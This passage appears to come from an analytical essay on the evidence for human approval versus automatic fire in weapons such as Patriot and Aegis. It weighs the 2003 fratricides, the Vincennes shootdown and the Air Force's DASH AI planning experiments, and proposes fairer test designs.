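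The errors that people catch and that become public are also often unusual. Petrov's case is famous because the alarm concerned a nuclear attack, and a reporter investigating the shootdown of one F/A-18 brought to light that Alpha Battery had nearly shot down a second. These cases show that people can catch such errors, but not how often they do.

Investigators also know the outcome. According to Hawley, the general who commissioned his team's review of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where the shootdowns were "almost inevitable". He would hardly have used that phrase if both aircraft had landed safely, even with the same training and software. Most of the 60 batteries in that war shot down no friendly aircraft, so general faults in Patriot can't fully explain the shootdowns.

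An armed service could reduce hindsight bias by giving reviewers case files with the outcomes removed, mixed with files on similar contacts that turned out well. Before learning what each target was, the reviewers would say whether the crew should have fired. If they often recommended firing at aircraft that proved friendly, they would have little reason to call the original crew careless.

Patriot's record of two fratricides in eleven engagements is also too small to give a precise fratricide rate. The observed rate is 18%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. If the true rate were 2%, two or more fratricides in eleven engagements would be surprising but possible, and if it were 52%, two or fewer would be about equally surprising. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the engagements as independent, whereas the same batteries, software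 and habits may have affected several of them.

The choice of denominator changes the result even more. Two aircraft out of eleven shots is 18%, while two out of 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. Someone can make Patriot look reckless with the first figure or safe with the second, but neither measures how well the crews checked the computer.

### The Army's Patriot test

No published operational test seems to have put an air defence system through the same scenarios with an approval step, with a veto step, and with prior authorisation alone. Armed forces may have run such a test in secret, since much of the official work on Patriot's failures is classified.

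The nearest public example is the Army's 2006 test of a larger Patriot coordination centre. According to Hawley, the Army tested this change together with wide-ranging software fixes. Even a clear improvement would not have shown which of the two caused it.

The fratricides that still occurred in the test are also hard to interpret, because the crews had completed their training events without reaching the performance goals. Hawley's team also saw test planners rewrite events to work around the crews' weaknesses. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, calls this kind of exercise a "hollow test", because it meets the requirement to hold a test but provides little information about the system.

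Hawley also criticizes Patriot's developers for assuming, without anyone having checked it in testing, that operators would make up for the computer's known trouble classifying tracks. Army testers treated the operators' performance as secondary and thought questionnaires could mostly cover it, but Hawley objects that operators new to a system often "don't know what they don't know".

Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, give some support to his objection. They interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including crew members, trainers and evaluators, and asked them to rank eight problems by how badly each could damage a mission. The soldiers ranked an incomplete understanding of the system highest, with a median score of 8, and automation bias near the bottom, with a median of 2. The warrant officers who specialise in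 the system worried about automation bias more than the others, but the groups were too small for a proper comparison.

Planted errors would reveal the habit of accepting a computer's label without realizing it, which people can't report in an interview. The soldiers may still be right that automation bias matters less than researchers think. Sixteen years after the shootdowns, Drzymala and colleagues wrote that researchers still did not know well enough how to train and evaluate the skills needed to supervise an automated system.

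### Software against planners in Las Vegas

The US Air Force has compared people with software more directly in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), three of which it ran in 2025. Companies and a military team had a week or two to write planning tools, which officers then used in simulated battles.

| Experiment | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
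| DASH 1 | Find possible actions against something on the battlefield | Decisions seven times faster, with software errors "on par" with human ones |
| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | Software made 10 plans in about 8 seconds, people made 3 in about 16 minutes |
| DASH 3 | Plan complete courses of action | 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48% of the human plans |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first design. Officers worked through a scenario without the new tools, then a similar one with them. Changing the scenario kept them from reusing remembered answers, but some of their improvement may have come from practice in the first round. The organisers could have separated the effect of practice from that of the tools by giving half the officers the tools first.

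In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). A person checking all of one tool's solutions in that hour would have less than 0.6 seconds for each. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, though the department said a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%.

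Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that not all the software's plans were viable and that a person would have to check them "for the foreseeable future" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). He gave the example of a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon to a target under cloud (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). The official claim that the software was as accurate as people could still be true, because many of the human plans may also have been unworkable.

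The 97% figure from DASH 3 is the most striking, but it is hard to evaluate. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports it as the share of plans with "viability and tactical validity", but she doesn't explain who judged the plans, by what standard, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. She also doesn't say how many plans there were. With 35 viable plans out of 36, for example, the tool would score 97%, but the 95% interval would reach down to about 85%.

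Seven teams built tools for DASH 3, and the Air Force also compared the best tool with typical human performance. If seven equally good tools each produced viable plans 80% of the time and the judges scored 20 plans from each, the top score would average about 91% through luck alone. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 48% and 97%, but a fair comparison would require running the winning tool again on new problems or comparing it with the best human team.

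The conditions were difficult for the people as well. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the organisers deliberately took participants outside their normal training and put them under stress. The participants used unclassified stand-ins for their usual systems and had to absorb about 20 pages of new material. The software had the same material, but the company behind the 97% tool first cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the text into a form its program could use.

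Much of the simulation also lacked weather, and staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The kind of mistake General Claude had described, in which cloud makes a weapon ineffective, may therefore have been less likely to appear.

DASH 3 is decent evidence that software can help stressed people plan an unfamiliar operation. It provides almost no evidence about firing decisions, because nobody had to decide whether an approaching object was a missile or an airliner, and the experiment didn't compare human approval with a human veto. Drafting a course of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. If software cuts planning from 19 minutes to one, commanders could use some of the 18 minutes saved for human checks.

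The 2026 experiments have not yet filled the gap. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH in which officers did baseline runs and then runs with the companies' tools, while the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Changing the rules would be useful in a weapons test because it would show whether a crew or a program was still following the old ones. But Henley reports no error rates for either set of runs.

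### Who gains from the answer

The people who run and describe these trials often have a stake in the result. Henley works in public affairs for the wing whose squadron hosts the DASH experiments. The companies kept the intellectual property in their DASH 2 tools, so a good result could help them win later contracts. Ohlund's office runs the programme and announces its successes. After a related experiment in May 2026, he said the data analysis was "ongoing" but that the early trends showed much faster decisions and validated the potential of human-machine teaming (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). He may be right, but he announced the conclusion before the analysis was complete. To his credit, he explained most of DASH 3's weaknesses to Breaking Defense himself.

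Programme offices face similar pressure with weapons already in service. Hawley writes that his team came under "enormous pressure" to support the release of the new Patriot software after the 2006 test, with a promise that the Army would fix the problems later. His team was not neutral either, because the Army was trying out ideas in line with the team's recommendations. He reported poor results anyway, which makes his account more credible.

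Companies have less reason to publicise cases in which the human step worked, but campaigners' incentives can also skew the evidence. A trial in which prior authorisation led to fewer wrongful engagements than human approval would weaken Human Rights Watch's safety argument for a ban, though not its arguments about dignity or accountability. Campaigners therefore have less reason to publicise cases in which the human step did harm.

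This doesn't make the evidence false, but it is a reason for both sides to agree on the scenarios, the scoring and the harm ratio before a test, and for the testers to publish the counts as well as the percentages. Critics of automation could write some of the surprises meant to fool the computer, and its supporters could write some of those meant to fool the crew.

### Does the 90-second scenario show that approval is unsafe?

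The timelines support Emil Michael on one point. If a 30-second approval leaves the interceptor too little time to reach the missile, waiting for approval is no better than having no defence. The missing comparison is therefore between firing automatically and not firing.

The earlier invented numbers assume that both errors do equal harm and that an immediate shot has a 90% chance of success. Under those assumptions, automatic fire is better than no defence only if more than about 53% of the alarms are real. If shooting down a harmless rocket were ten times as bad as letting a missile through, the threshold would rise to about 92%. Without an estimate of the share of alarms that are real, we can't use Michael's scenario to determine whether a human makes things worse.

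Testers could get closer to an answer with infrared recordings of real rocket launches. They would have the software decide at the earliest possible firing time and again 30 seconds later, then give trained officers the same data. Some runs should include the launch notices that countries had issued, because people could use them to rule out harmless rockets in advance. Space launches would supply the harmless cases, but most of the attacks would have to be simulated. Even 300 harmless launches without a false alarm would not rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%.

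### Does Vincennes show that humans should be removed?

The Vincennes crew misreported data that Aegis had right, and Admiral Fogarty thought Captain Rogers might have held fire on the Aegis data alone. That compares a well-informed human captain with a badly informed one, so it doesn't show that Aegis should have made the decision. Nobody has published a comparison with the same ship firing automatically under known rules.

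If the Navy still has Aegis recordings from the Gulf in 1988, it could run them through the automatic rules available at the time and count how many airliners the ship would have fired at. The test should cover several months of traffic, because a rule that would not have fired at Flight 655 could still have fired at another airliner a week later. With more than 1,000 commercial flights a week, ten weeks of recordings would cover over 10,000 flights. Even if the rules fired at none of them, the true rate of firing at airliners could still be as high as about one in 3,300.

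The Navy would also have to include simulated attacks, because otherwise rules that never allowed firing would pass the test by sparing every airliner. In another set of runs, human crews should have a display that shows whether an aircraft is climbing. The crew of USS Sides judged the same aircraft correctly, so a better arrangement of people and displays might do at least as well as automatic fire.

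### Does Patriot show that humans must be kept?

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, a Tornado and an F/A-18, after the system's computer mislabelled them. A crew had approved the shot at the Tornado, while the battery that shot down the F/A-18 was in automatic mode. With one fratricide under each arrangement, the two cases are hardly evidence for either, though many people conclude from them that a person must approve every shot.

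Knowing how many of the eleven engagements took place in each mode would help only a little. Suppose crews had approved two of them and the system had fired automatically in the other nine, with one fratricide in each mode. The fratricide rate would be 50% with approval and 11% without it, but chance could explain the gap. If two fratricides fell at random among the eleven engagements, at least one would be among the two approved engagements about a third of the time.

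The evidence lacks a comparison of human approval and automatic fire in which the computer makes the same mistakes and the same real missiles arrive. Real missiles matter to this comparison because a crew that checked every track more carefully might have been too late for some of the nine that Patriot stopped. The Defense Science Board's call for more operator involvement may well be good advice, but it was based on a review of what had gone wrong, not a trial of this kind.

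The Army could run the trial in a simulator, using false tracks like those that Patriot displayed in 2003. Every run would need the same software and crews who had met the required standard. Some crews should have a minute to decide and others ten seconds, since the British and American accounts of the Tornado shootdown differ by about that much. If trained crews rejected most of the false tracks in a minute but few in ten seconds, the Army would have good reason to require human approval for distant targets and to rely on preset rules for close ones.
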